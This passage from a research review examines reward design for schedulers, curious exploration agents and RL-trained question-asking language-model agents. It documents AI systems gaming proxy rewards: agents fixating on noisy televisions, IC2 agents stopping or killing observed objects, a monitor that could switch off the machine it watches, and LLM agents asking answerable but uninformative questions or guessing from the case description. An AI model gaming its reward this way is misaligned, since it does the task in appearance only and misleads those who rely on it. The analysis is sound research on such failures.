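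Kriouile and Assaad take the index for age from earlier work and derive the one for their distance-based penalty. If n is the number of steps since the last reading and ρ is the probability that a transmission succeeds, the indices are

- for age: ρn(n + 1)/2 + n + 1;
- for the distance-based penalty: dp[ρn³/3 + (1 + ρ/2)n² + (1 + ρ/6 + 1/ρ)n + 1/ρ].

The age index does not depend on the source's properties. In one simulation, half of the sources move with probability 0.1 per step and the other half with probability 0.9, with d = 5 and ρ = 0.5 throughout. The penalty index of a fast source is 9 immediately after a reading, while that of a slow source is 7.25 after two steps and 13.5 after three. A scheduler using the penalty index will poll a fast source it has just read before a slow one it last read two steps ago, whereas an age-based scheduler would poll the slow one first.

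In the simulations, the penalty index led to a lower average penalty than both the age index and an age index multiplied by d and p. Kriouile and Assaad calculated these averages from the simulated movements of the sources, so the comparison does not rely on the scheduler's own estimates. It does assume that the scheduler has the right parameters.

Zanni and colleagues (August 2026) remove several of the simplifying assumptions about the source, though not that one. They allow any pattern of transitions between states, and their monitor reports the most probable state instead of always repeating the last reading. Its belief depends only on the last state observed and the number of steps since, because a successful poll reveals the state exactly and a failed one reveals nothing about it. On a reliable link, the best policy is therefore a short table of how long to wait after each possible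 reading before polling again.

For unreliable links, they propose waiting for a set time and then polling until a reading gets through. In a simulation with a stable source, the penalty per step, which includes a fixed amount for each request, was 0.5294 for this policy, 0.5293 for the best policy they could compute, and 1.3709 for polling at every step. With nine sources and two polls per step, their index policies reduced the penalty by about 25% compared with random polling, and by 38% when later penalties counted for more. Random polling is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how much worse an age-based scheduler would have done.

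Cosandal, Ulukus and Akar (October 2026), in *Minimizing Age of Incorrect Information in Pull-Based Remote Estimation*, extended the problem to readings that arrive one step late. With this delay, the source's current state is always uncertain, and they train the monitor's policy by deep reinforcement learning on a joint belief about the state and the penalty. The monitor is given the source's transition probabilities in advance. *Minimizing the Age of Incorrect Information for Unknown Markovian Source* (2022) addresses the harder case where the scheduler has to learn about the source while polling it.

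### Schedulers trained on estimated benefits

Three studies trained or tested schedulers with rewards that the system could compute largely from its own estimates. None shows a trained policy exploiting its reward at the expense of accuracy. Two measured true error and found that the trained policy tracked the world well. The third did not report true error.

*Adaptive Scheduling* (Jonah, Yoo and Sthapit, 2026) presents a scheduler that learns Whittle indices from experience. For each sensor and each level of staleness, it estimates the long-run value of polling and of waiting, and uses the difference as the index. This is simpler than Whittle's definition because it applies no charge to later polls. A bonus for rarely tried choices keeps the scheduler exploring. With 15 sensors and three polls per step, the scheduler needs about 600 bytes of memory and 0.19 milliseconds per decision, compared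 with 3.93 megabytes and 1.20 milliseconds for a deep Q-network, which learns values for all the sensors together.

The learner's reward is the negative of an estimated age of incorrect information. Each polled sensor sends a smoothed value and its current rate of change, and the monitor extrapolates in a straight line until the next reading. The estimate is the time since the last reading multiplied by the reported rate. In a test with 30 simulated temperature sensors whose readings rose and fell over 500, 200 or 50 steps, the learner earned more reward than either polling in rotation or polling the sensor with the oldest reading. It also polled the sensors with the fastest-changing readings most often. Jonah and colleagues treat this as evidence that the monitor stays accurately informed, but they report rewards and polling counts, not the gap between the monitor's estimates and the simulated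 temperatures.

The estimated penalty measures how far the monitor's extrapolation has moved, not how wrong it is. If a temperature rises at a steady rate, the extrapolation is exact but the penalty keeps growing. If the monitor polls a sensor just when its temperature peaks, the reported rate is zero, and the penalty stays at zero however long the monitor waits. For one of the fastest sensors, the estimate would be wrong by the full range of the temperature 25 steps later. A policy that maximised this reward would have no reason to poll that sensor again. This mismatch is only theoretical, because noise makes a rate of exactly zero unlikely and the exploration bonus would probably bring the learner back eventually. Comparing the estimates with the simulated temperatures would show whether the trained policy leaves such sensors unread.

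In an earlier study, *Information-Driven Adaptive Sensing Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Murad, Bach and colleagues (2020) criticised their own previous reward for counting activity. That reward, designed for sensors that harvest energy from their surroundings, increased when the sensor took more samples, whether or not the samples were valuable. Their new system monitored workplace noise in 15-minute slots. The sensor could measure 100 of the 672 slots in a week, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a mean and a variance for every slot, estimated the rest. The policy's reward at the end of each day was the average of 1/σ², where σ² is the model's variance for a slot. Murad and colleagues call this average Fisher information.

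| Sampling policy | Reward measure | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced | 4826.50 | 0.94 |
| Learned | 7274.84 | 0.86 |
| Oracle that knows future readings | 7331.03 | 0.85 |

The reward measure rose by 51% and the error fell by about 9%, so the proxy and the true objective both improved. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single test week and a good policy chosen from about 120 training runs. Murad and colleagues also had to assume that a confident model is close to correct. They argue that the model becomes confident only when measurements at similar moments agree. But in a standard Gaussian process with fixed settings, the variance depends on when the sensor measured, not what values it found, so contradictory readings would not lower the reward.

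A reward that averages 1/σ² can favor less accurate estimates even when the variances are correct. Suppose one schedule leaves two slots with variances of 1 and 1, and another leaves them with 0.1 and 10. The second schedule earns about five times the reward because the slot with variance 0.1 dominates the average. Its expected squared error is also about five times as high.

*Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Sensor Selection in Maritime Surveillance* (Starodubov, Prabowo and colleagues, July 2026) provides the most thorough comparison with the truth, using a simulation of a marina in Cyprus. Its learned policy tracks a small vessel by activating one of five sensors each second: three cameras and two LiDAR units, which measure distance with laser light. A particle filter estimates the vessel's position and velocity, representing the belief as 500 weighted guesses.

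The policy's reward was the information gained from each reading, measured after the vessel's predicted movement. With only one vessel to watch, this mostly favors accurate tracking, although a reward of this kind can credit a policy for uncertainty that enters between readings. If uncertainty is roughly Gaussian, random motion with a variance of 1 adds 0.50 bits of uncertainty to a position estimate with a variance of 1, but only 0.16 bits to one with a variance of 4. A precise tracker therefore has more new uncertainty to remove at each step and receives more reward in the long run.

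Starodubov and colleagues also used the vessel's true position in two places. The simulator set the reward to zero whenever no sensor could observe the vessel, and the researchers kept the version of the policy with the lowest true position error on separate validation routes. This selection would have rejected a version that earned high rewards but tracked the vessel badly, so the final results cannot show whether reward and accuracy ever diverged during training.

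The study compared the learned policy with running all five sensors at once. Both had errors of about 5 metres close to the marina and 13 to 14 metres at middle distance. Running all the sensors was slightly better in most comparisons, but the differences stayed within margins the researchers had set in advance, 2 metres of error and 2% of lost tracking time. This was a fairly easy test of the policy because the sensors' fields of view overlapped little, so often only one sensor was useful.

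In the far zone, both lost the vessel about 45% of the time, against more than 60% for random selection. The error of about 25 metres there includes only the steps on which the tracker had not lost the vessel, so it would be misleadingly low without the figure for lost time. Because running every sensor did not prevent these losses, Starodubov and colleagues attribute them mainly to poor coverage. They found that no sensor covered the vessel's true position on 17.9% of steps in that zone. That is less than half of the lost time, but a tracker that loses a vessel in a gap may take a while to find it again.

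## Simulated agents rewarded for novelty or for predictability

A scheduler in a sensor network chooses only which reading to take, but an agent in a simulated world also decides where to go and can change what there is to see. Rewards for the real task are often too rare for such an agent to learn from, so researchers add an *intrinsic reward*, which the agent computes from its own observations and predictions. Some intrinsic rewards favour surprising observations and others favour predictable ones, but both kinds can keep an agent from learning about most of its world.

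### Curiosity and the noisy TV

Artificial curiosity usually means a reward for prediction error. The agent trains a model f to predict what it will see next, and its reward is the size of the model's mistake. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, used

rₜ = ‖f(xₜ, aₜ) − φ(xₜ₊₁)‖²,

where xₜ is the image at step t, aₜ is the action, and φ is a network that condenses an image into a shorter list of numbers. As the model learns a place, the reward there falls and the agent should move on.

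Burda and colleagues trained agents on this reward alone in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games. With one kind of learned features, the curious agents scored more game points than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, for example, breaking bricks creates increasingly complicated patterns, while losing the last life brings back the familiar opening screen. Burda and colleagues suggest that seeking novelty tends to raise scores because game designers are good at leading players through new material. In some games, such as Atlantis, a curious agent did worse than a random one.

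One of the environments was a 3D maze with a television that the agent could control. A random picture never becomes easier to predict, so the reward for looking at it never runs out. Burda and colleagues concluded that an agent that causes the randomness can reward itself without making any progress. Their learned features didn't prevent this. The network learned them by predicting the agent's action from the images before and after it, so they tend to leave out whatever the agent can't affect. As *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains, this can filter out a television that flickers by itself, but not one that the agent controls.

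*Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues, 2018) reports similar behaviour in mazes without a television. Agents had to find a goal in randomly generated mazes, and one of their nine actions was to fire. An agent with a prediction-error reward learned to keep firing, which produced interesting images but did not help it find the goal. The paper proposes rewarding an observation only if the agent would need more than a set number of steps to reach it from the observations in its memory. Changing the channel on a television takes one step, so it earns little. In test mazes with very rare rewards, an agent trained with this method reached the goal at least twice as often as the prediction-error agent. With no task reward at all, it covered at least four times as much area.

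### What a curious agent ends up knowing

Those experiments measured progress through a maze, whereas Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, measured what the agent had learned. Their world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each showing a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell's pattern stays fixed. In the other half, each visit produces a new random pattern. After 35,000 steps, Bhaskara and Wang tested the agent's model only on the half with fixed patterns. The table gives averages over five runs.

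| Reward | Prediction error on the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Fall in prediction error after one training step | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

On the random patterns, a model that predicts 0.5 for every pixel has an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, so an agent rewarded for prediction error could never have its reward fall much below that. Within a few thousand steps, the agent was spending all its time among these patterns, and it learned essentially nothing about the half it could have learned. This is a clear case of learned gaming if the true objective is an accurate model.

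The second row of the table shows a remedy that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, which is to reward improvement in the model instead of its error. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) describes this as moving from what surprises the agent to what it is coming to understand. The model can't make lasting improvement on noise, but progress measured from one training step on one observation is very erratic, and in this grid the agent did worse than random movement.

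Bhaskara and Wang instead train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much error will remain in each cell once the model has finished learning. The reward is the model's current error minus that estimate. If the estimate is too low for a noisy cell, the reward stays high and the agent keeps returning, which helps to correct the critic. But when the estimate is too high for a learnable cell, the agent has little reason to return and collect the data that would correct it. In the experiment, the agent spent 71% of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 95% when it knew the true noise level. Bhaskara and Wang have tested the method only in this grid.

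Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, tried a similar reward in more varied worlds. They compare the current model's error with a second network's estimate of the previous model's error. In one test, the agent drives a car in a valley and has an extra action that freezes the car and replaces its true position and speed with random numbers. An agent with the kind of features that Burda and colleagues used visited 91% of the possible positions and speeds without this action, but only 13% with it. The new method fell from 77% to 67%. A method that rewards disagreement among several models did better than the new method without the action (91%) and only slightly worse with it (61%). Results varied widely across the five runs, so the gap between 67% and 61% is weak evidence that the new method is better.

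Hou and colleagues also argue that their reward rises and falls with information gain. Under their assumptions, they prove that the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gain and is zero exactly when the gain is zero. This does not rule out a high reward for a small gain. They still describe robust exploration around noisy televisions as an open problem.

Other approaches change what the agent is curious about. According to *Online Reward-Punishment Learning from Fixed-Channel Perceptual Event Streams without Environment Rewards* (2026), Tinker, Doya and Tani found that curiosity about hidden states resists noisy observations better than curiosity based on prediction error. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) rewards agents for reaching places whose futures seem improbable, and its agent covered every cell of a 256-by-256 grid that contained a noisy region.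 This shows that the agent did not get stuck, but it does not measure how much the agent learned.

In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove that the best policies for several common rewards avoid the useful observation. Better training cannot repair such a reward. Their example is a machine with an alarm that will ring once or never. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, but then switches off a display of random digits and colours. Play keeps the display on and reveals nothing about the alarm's future. Every policy that maximises a discounted reward for surprise chooses play, as does every policy that maximises a particular bonus for rare observations over at least 64 steps. A discounted reward for information gain about the alarm leads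 the agent to inspect.

Some rewards for changing an agent's beliefs also fail. Suppose there are 16 equally likely possibilities. One action immediately identifies the correct possibility, while another answers three yes-or-no questions in succession and leaves two possibilities open. If the reward is the total absolute change in the agent's probabilities, the first action earns 15/16 + 15 × 1/16 = 1.875. Each of the three answers earns 1, so the second action earns 3 despite providing less information. Information gain would rank the actions correctly, giving them 4 bits and 3 bits. These mismatches are theoretical, and Viteri and colleagues disclose that AI systems contributed throughout the work, including to the proofs.

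### The dark room

An agent rewarded for low surprise has no incentive to watch a noisy television, but it may prefer a dark room where nothing happens. Critics raised this *dark-room problem* against the free-energy principle, a neuroscience theory that living things act to keep their sensory surprise low. Friston, Thornton and Clark replied in 2012 that surprise depends on what an agent expects. An animal that expects food and varied surroundings would find a permanently dark room surprising and would leave.

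*Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (Da Costa, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) gives a more recent formal version, in which an agent minimises the sum of risk and ambiguity. *Risk* is the divergence between the states it predicts and the states it prefers. *Ambiguity* is the uncertainty that would remain about its observations if it knew the true state.

Suppose the two-machine monitor can check A, check B, or read a disconnected sensor that always shows "no signal", and has no preference about where it looks. None of these choices affects the machines, so all three carry equal risk. All three also have zero ambiguity, because the real sensors make no errors and the disconnected one never varies. The monitor therefore has no reason to check either machine. If B's sensor gave a wrong reading one time in ten, checking B would have an ambiguity of 0.47 bits, and the monitor would prefer the disconnected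 sensor to B's. Da Costa and colleagues acknowledge this tendency and compare it to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the view is clearer there.

The 2012 reply therefore works only if the agent's preferences give it a reason to look. That may be a reasonable assumption about animals, but the designer of a monitor has to write those preferences, which still means specifying the true objective. Adding information gain to the reward, as many active-inference agents do, gives them a reason to look, but also to watch noise.

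Rhinehart, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Information is Power*, object to an earlier proof that predictable observations imply a predictable world. The proof assumes a smooth one-to-one correspondence between states and observations, which fails whenever an agent sees only part of its surroundings. In one of their experiments, the agent sees only a small area around itself, in a world where an empty room adjoins a room with two moving particles. The agent can "tag" a particle within view, which permanently stops the particle. The table gives average results over 150 test episodes from three training runs.

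| Policy or reward | Particles in view | Particles stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 28% | 61% |
| Low surprise in observations | 27% | 25% |
| Low belief entropy | 1% | 6% |
| Information gain | 55% | 0% |
| IC2, the paper's main method | 66% | 95% |
| Scripted policy that knows the true state | 91% | 98% |

Agents rewarded for unsurprising observations often hid in the empty room, but on average they saw the particles about as often as random agents did. In a larger version with five particles, they saw the particles less often than random agents did (9% versus 14%).

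The result for low belief entropy is more troubling because this reward should make an agent look at the particles, since its belief about a moving particle it can't see should be uncertain. Yet the trained agent had the particles in view only 1% of the time, and never in the larger version. Its learned belief may have been too confident about particles it couldn't see. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that an agent whose model does not represent moving objects could choose not to move, and they trained a separate exploration policy to collect data for the model. Training may also have failed to find a better policy. Comparing the beliefs with the particles' true positions would help show whether the agent gamed an overconfident belief or failed to gather information.

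### Making the world easier to predict

The successful method, Intrinsic Control via Information Capture (IC2), is often summarised as minimising belief entropy, but its reward is different. It compares the present belief qₜ with q̄ₜ, the average of all the agent's beliefs so far in the episode:

rₜ = −KL(qₜ ‖ q̄ₜ),

where KL measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero when they are identical. The agent earns most when its belief stays the same, so it has a reason to find moving objects and stop them. In a shooting game, it killed 28 monsters per episode without receiving any game reward, twice as many as a random agent and about as many as an agent trained on the game's own score. The information-gain agent killed almost none. It kept a nearby monster in the centre of its view, where the monster's movements continued to supply information.

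Another agent, rewarded for both information gain and a stable belief, trapped a moving box against a wall without freezing it. The box kept bouncing between the wall and the agent. Rhinehart and colleagues suspect that the agent allowed the box some movement because this earned more information gain.

The IC2 reward has a weakness that did not show up in these results. Any constant belief earns a reward of zero, the maximum, even if the belief is completely ignorant. A monitor that never checks machine B and always gives it even odds of being up would earn this maximum. If it checked B at every step, its belief would jump between certainty of "up" and certainty of "down" while the average stayed near even odds, and the reward would be about −1 bit per step. A monitor that cannot control B would therefore do best by never checking it. The agents in the experiments did learn to search, but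 they could stop or kill what they found.

Whether such control is desirable depends on the true objective. A robot that guards a room or keeps a temperature steady is supposed to make its surroundings more predictable, but a monitor is usually supposed to report how something behaves without interference. If the monitor could switch machine B off, B would always be down and the monitor's estimate would always be right, so even scoring that estimate against B's true state would not reveal the problem. The designer would have to record what the policy changed, or give it no actions that affect the machines, as with the shopping-mall cameras. Rhinehart and colleagues warn that without safeguards their agents might learn to trap or destroy living things, and that several robots might learn to disable one another.

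### Agents that control their own gaze

In *Active Vision Reinforcement Learning under Limited Visual Observability*, Shang and Ryoo (2023) study agents whose gaze does not affect the world. Their method, SUGARL, trains two policies together: a motor policy that plays the game and a sensory policy that chooses which part of the screen to see. In the Atari tests, the agent sees a square 20, 30 or 50 pixels wide on an 84-by-84-pixel screen, and the sensory policy chooses among 16 positions for the square.

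Both policies receive the game's reward plus a weighted penalty,

−(1 − p(aₜ | oₜ, oₜ₊₁)),

where oₜ and oₜ₊₁ are two successive views and p is the probability that a separate network gives to the motor action the agent actually took. The penalty is small if the views make the agent's own action easy to infer. Shang and Ryoo's reasoning is that a view without the player's character is probably a poor one for deciding what to do.

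The same reward could lead an agent to watch itself too closely. A driver who looked only at the steering wheel would make every steering action easy to infer but would not see the road. The motor policy could also game the penalty, because it shares the reward. If it always took the same action, the network could predict that action from any view. The game's reward discourages both behaviours, but how strongly depends on the penalty's weight.

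The Atari results do not show either habit dominating. In Battlezone, the sensory policy concentrated on the gunsight and the areas where enemies appear. In Boxing and Freeway, it looked more widely and sometimes followed the player's character or another important object. With the largest view, SUGARL scored 0.805 with the penalty and 0.421 without it, on a scale where 1 is the score of a standard agent that sees the whole screen. These scores are interquartile means over 26 games, which leave out the lowest and highest quarters of the results, so they could hide games in which the penalty did harm. They also don't measure how well the agent knew the state of the game.

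Results on robot tasks were more mixed. SUGARL's best version beat every hand-chosen camera view at wiping a table, opening a door and fitting a nut. At lifting a block, the complete versions scored between 79 and 89, while a standard agent with a camera mounted on the robot's hand scored 234. The learned gaze was not the best available for lifting, but the penalty may not be the cause, since SUGARL also had to learn two policies from the same amount of experience. Shang and Ryoo acknowledge that their reward depends only on the agent's own actions, and suggest adding rewards for new information or for predicting other objects.

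## Training experiments with agents that ask questions

An agent that questions a person can ask almost anything and then has to work out what the reply implies, whereas an agent that moves its gaze around a screen chooses from a short list of views. Language models are often poor at asking questions and interpreting the replies, even before training. *BALAR* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing questions, describes models that ask vague or redundant questions. It also cites evidence that strong models are often less accurate when prompted to ask questions than when they answer at once from partial information.

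Training with an outcome-only reward, which scores just the final answer, does not reliably fix this. In agents that questioned simulated patients and users, Zou and colleagues found a pattern they call *information self-locking*, in which poor questions and poor use of the replies each prevent training from correcting the other.

### Measuring questions and belief updates separately

Zou and colleagues distinguish *action selection*, which is choosing the next question, from *belief tracking*, which is revising the belief after each reply. One language model alternates between the two, writing a question in one turn and, in the next, a number for each answer or quantity it is trying to determine. The researchers take these numbers as a measure of the model's belief, though the numbers may not match whatever inside the model produces its decisions.

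In the first testbed, preference estimation, a simulated user has hidden weights between 0 and 1 for the attributes of films. The agent knows how each film scores on each attribute and starts by guessing 0.5 for every weight. In the PE-G version, it asks the user to compare two films on only two or three attributes. A question counts as informative if each film scores higher than the other on at least one of those attributes. If the question covers only humor and suspense, and one film scores higher on both, no user can prefer the other film, so the reply gives no information about the weights. Belief tracking is the change in cosine similarity between the estimated and true weights.

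The second testbed, MediQ, gives the agent a short case description and a medical question with four possible answers. Another language model plays the patient. Action selection is measured by the number of new clinical facts a question brings out, and belief tracking by the change in the agent's margin between the correct answer and its strongest rival. The action selection measure is crude because it counts a new fact whether or not it bears on the diagnosis.

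The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. On both testbeds, belief tracking improved slightly as the reward rose, but the questions did not become more informative.

To find out why, Zou and colleagues kept the questions and replies fixed but replaced the agent's belief updates with those of a stronger updater, either hand-written rules or a frontier language model. Informative questions then correlated much more strongly with reward than when the agent updated its own belief. Since the questions and replies were identical, the difference must come from the updating. The agent had asked some useful questions but had not used the replies to improve its final answer.

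### Replacing every reply with "Unknown"

The researchers ran their "Unknown" test on MediQ, replacing every patient reply and leaving everything else unchanged.

| Accuracy on MediQ (%) | Real replies | Every reply "Unknown" | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.25 | 30.50 | 10.75 |
| After training | 61.00 | 55.50 | 5.50 |
| Gain from training | 19.75 | 25.00 | |

Training raised the agent's accuracy by 25 points when it received no replies and by 19.75 points when it did. The agent starts with equal support for all four answers, so if it is right 55.5% of the time without replies, it must be taking its answers from the case description. A measure of belief consistency also rose, from 78.7 to 92.8. Zou and colleagues interpret this as stubbornness, since the agent sticks more closely to its first judgement, but a better first judgement would also need less revision.

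The smaller drop after training is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent had fewer errors left for the replies to correct. Before training, the agent got 69.5% of cases wrong without replies, and the replies corrected a net 10.75 percentage points, or about 15% of those errors. After training, it got 44.5% wrong without replies, and the replies corrected a net 5.50 points, or about 12% of the errors. By this measure, the agent used the replies almost as well as before.

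All four scores are multiples of 0.25, which suggests a test of 400 cases. In a test of that size, chance could plausibly explain the difference between the two drops, but not the 25-point rise. The scores also differ from those in the paper's main results, where, after ordinary training, Qwen scores 50.50 on MediQ and Llama, the other model tested, scores 63.50. The safest conclusion is that training mostly taught the agent to answer from the description.

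### Why each weakness preserves the other

A simple formula shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent can get the right answer from the description with probability g. When it can't, it succeeds only if it asks a useful question, with probability q, and then uses the reply correctly, with probability c. Its accuracy is

g + (1 − g)qc.

The product qc is the share of remaining errors that the replies correct, which was about 15% before training and 12% after. If g is 0.5 and q and c are both 0.1, raising q to 0.2 adds only 0.005 to accuracy, because the agent wastes most of the useful replies. The same increase would add 0.045 if c were 0.9. With c still at 0.1, raising g by 0.1 adds 0.099, even if the questions don't improve. Better guessing therefore raises the reward about twenty times as much as better questions do. As the guesses improve, the factor 1 − g shrinks, which further weakens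 the incentive to ask.

Zou and colleagues prove a more general result about the interaction of q and c. They define I as how much the agent's questions would raise an ideal Bayesian reasoner's probability for the true answer over an episode, and C as the sum of the upward steps in the agent's own probability for the true answer. An agent is in the locking regime when I and C are both small.

The argument starts with an agent that updates badly. Its belief in the true answer ends up much the same whichever question it asks, so every question leads to nearly the same expected reward. Reinforcement learning works from *advantages*, the amounts by which some choices turn out better than the agent's average choice. Here these are small, and the signal for better questions is at most proportional to C. In the other direction, an agent that asks poor questions receives little evidence, so good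 and bad updating also earn nearly the same reward. For a small training step of size η, the result is

- rise in I ≤ ηαC;
- rise in C ≤ η(βI + β′C),

apart from terms that vanish faster than η. The constants α, β and β′ depend on the problem.

The two quantities can therefore grow by at most a fixed percentage per update. If that maximum were 1%, an agent that started at one hundredth of the level needed to escape would take at least 460 updates, and the PPO runs lasted 200. This limit on growth does not prove that the quantities will fall or that the agent will stay locked forever.

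The theorem assumes that the true answer stays fixed, that the same question always gets the same reply, and that the expected reward depends smoothly on the agent's final belief in the truth. It also assumes that harmful updates are equally likely after every question, although a confusing reply might well mislead a weak agent more than a plain one. Another assumption limits the progress from any single reply to a fixed multiple of C. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because it implies that a weak updater can gain little from even the best question.

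The proof treats training the agent to ask questions and training it to update its belief as separate steps, but in a language model both change the same weights. It also assumes that the agent's belief can improve no more than an ideal reasoner's would from the same replies. The MediQ agent's progress came largely from the description, so the theorem explains why its questions did not improve but not why its reward rose.

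### Shifting credit without changing the reward

The proposed remedy, AREW, keeps the outcome reward and also marks individual turns. A question that brings out useful information gets +1 and an uninformative one gets −1. Belief updates get similar marks. AREW then raises the advantage of each turn marked +1 and lowers that of each turn marked −1. It scales these adjustments to sum to zero within a conversation, so an agent cannot increase its total reward by collecting positive marks. If a conversation has two useful questions and six useless ones, each useful question gains λ/2 and each useless one loses λ/6, where λ sets the size of the adjustments.

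Zou and colleagues tested AREW on seven tasks in three domains and two versions of a telecom customer-service benchmark. The table shows average reward, multiplied by 100, on the seven tasks after ordinary PPO and after PPO with both kinds of hint. PE-F is preference estimation with all attributes compared at once, and FloDial is a set of troubleshooting dialogues.

| Task | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, AREW | Llama, ordinary | Llama, AREW |
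|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-G, two attributes | 24.00 | 49.33 | 27.33 | 54.67 |
| PE-G, three attributes | 18.33 | 80.33 | 11.00 | 77.67 |
| PE-F, eight attributes | 30.52 | 47.89 | 55.21 | 61.28 |
| PE-F, six attributes | 32.03 | 44.47 | 6.00 | 54.65 |
| MediQ | 50.50 | 61.25 | 63.50 | 70.75 |
| FloDial, easy | 37.33 | 41.00 | 24.33 | 44.33 |
| FloDial, hard | 21.33 | 42.33 | 31.00 | 49.00 |

Both gains of more than 60 points come from one task. The median of the fourteen gains is 19 points, and the smallest is under 4. In the telecom version where the agent works with a simulated user, AREW raised the average reward from 0.20 to 0.50 after 70 training steps.

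Results probably vary a lot from run to run. Ordinary training raised Llama's score from 3.14 to 55.21 on preferences with eight attributes, but only from 5.70 to 6.00 with six, which should be the easier task. When Zou and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the hints on PE-G with three attributes, Qwen's score fell from 80.3 to 40.0, but reversing 20% only lowered it to 65.0. Reversing half should make the hints useless, but the score was still 30.3, compared with 18.3 for ordinary training. Gains of ten points or less could therefore be due to chance.

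The trained models are also small and date from 2024. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74.67 on MediQ with no extra training, higher than any of them. If the theorem is right, a model that starts with good belief tracking should be less likely to lock.

### Whether an agent could game the hints

Several of the intermediate rewards, as defined, could be earned by behaviour they aren't meant to encourage. In MediQ, a question earns +1 if the patient can answer it and the agent hasn't asked it before, so an agent could collect rewards by asking about irrelevant facts that the patient knows. The reward for belief updates requires the belief to move at least as far as it would have after the reply "Unknown", but does not require it to move towards the right answer.

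FloDial gives +1 for "Yes", 0 for "No" and −1 for "Unknown". A question with a 95% chance of "Yes" and a 5% chance of "No" would earn 0.95 on average and provide 0.29 bits of information, while one with even odds of "Yes" or "No" would earn 0.50 and provide a full bit. The scoring therefore favours questions that the agent already expects to be answered "Yes".

Results on MediQ give some reason to suspect that agents trained with AREW partly learned to ask answerable questions rather than informative ones. The study's own score for informative questions was 0.222 after ordinary training and 0.539 with AREW, but this score closely resembles the hints used in training. When GPT-5 rated the questions against a rubric, the scores were only 0.275 and 0.335, though the two scales aren't directly comparable. GPT-5 did find a large improvement in belief tracking, from 0.355 to 0.666, and accuracy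 also rose.

Zou and colleagues also corrupted the hints on PE-G with three attributes, changing each negative mark to a positive one with a fixed probability. They compared AREW with the more obvious method of adding the hints to the reward.

| Chance of changing a negative mark | Method | Ratio of positive to negative marks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Hints added to reward | 5.94 | 23.33 |
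| 30% | AREW | 1.58 | 30.67 |
| 50% | Hints added to reward | 7.26 | 17.33 |
| 50% | AREW | 4.22 | 26.00 |

Agents trained with the hints added to their reward earned many positive marks but had little success, which Zou and colleagues call chasing the critiques. At 50% corruption, these agents did about as well as agents given ordinary training, which scored 18.33.

The changes to the marks were random, so the agents could not aim for wrongly marked turns. If all turns were of similar length, the ratios imply that roughly three quarters of the agents' marked turns had positive marks before the corruption. An agent can apparently satisfy most of the hints and still fail the task. AREW was less vulnerable, but its score still fell from 80.33 with clean hints to 26.00 with corrupted ones. Adding clean hints to the reward worked nearly as well as AREW with clean hints, scoring 73.67.

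*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) trains a model on Twenty Questions with a reward for information gain. The gain is calculated from a specified model of the game, so the agent cannot raise its reward by reporting a more confident belief. The hidden object stays the same throughout, so the agent also has no incentive to seek reward from things that keep becoming uncertain again.

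The study found that rewarding the information gain expected before the reply worked better than rewarding the gain actually obtained. With 16 equally likely objects, asking about one particular object yields 4 bits if the guess is right but only 0.34 bits on average, whereas a question that halves the list always yields 1 bit. Rewarding the actual gain can therefore give a lucky guess a higher reward than the better question.

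### Good questions blamed for a bad ending

In *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how conversations go wrong after a promising start. They measure *belief deviation* by comparing the agent's belief with that of an ideal Bayesian reasoner. They measure the belief's distance from the truth by −log b(s*), where b(s*) is the probability the agent gives to the true answer. They assume that an imperfect agent's updating errors grow at least in proportion to this distance. Beyond some distance, the errors outweigh anything the agent learns from a reply, and it stops making progress on average, which they call a *belief trap*.

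The trap also distorts training. An agent might ask three good questions, lose track of the replies, repeat itself for ten turns and then answer wrongly. The algorithm spreads the blame back over the whole conversation, including the good questions. The paper's theorem gives a condition under which the average credit for an early question becomes negative. With almost no discounting of later steps, this happens if

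κρL > Δ,

where Δ is the number of steps from the question to the trap, L is the number of steps after it, ρ is the minimum average fall in b(s*) per trapped step, and κ is the minimum rate at which the algorithm's predicted reward changes with b(s*). If the predicted reward lies between 0 and 1, the left side cannot exceed 1, while Δ is at least 1, so the condition can't be met. Early credit may still turn negative, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. In failed conversations on two tasks, the researchers did find that credit for the early text drifted downwards, and that removing the trapped ending reduced the drift.

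The remedy, T³, ends a training conversation when progress appears to have stalled. In a puzzle where the agent must identify hidden circuits, it ends the conversation after three turns in which the agent rules out no candidates. In preference estimation, it does so after the estimate moves away from the true weights twice in a row. Across 18 comparisons on five tasks, its effect ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 41, with a median gain of about 3.5.

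Part of T³'s benefit may come from shorter conversations. On the circuit puzzle, ordinary PPO scored 61.67, and stopping at random with a 10% chance per step raised the score to 69.00, compared with 77.83 for T³. T³ protects good questions that come before a bad ending, but it can do little for an agent that asks no good questions. AREW can use any conversation that contains both better and worse turns.

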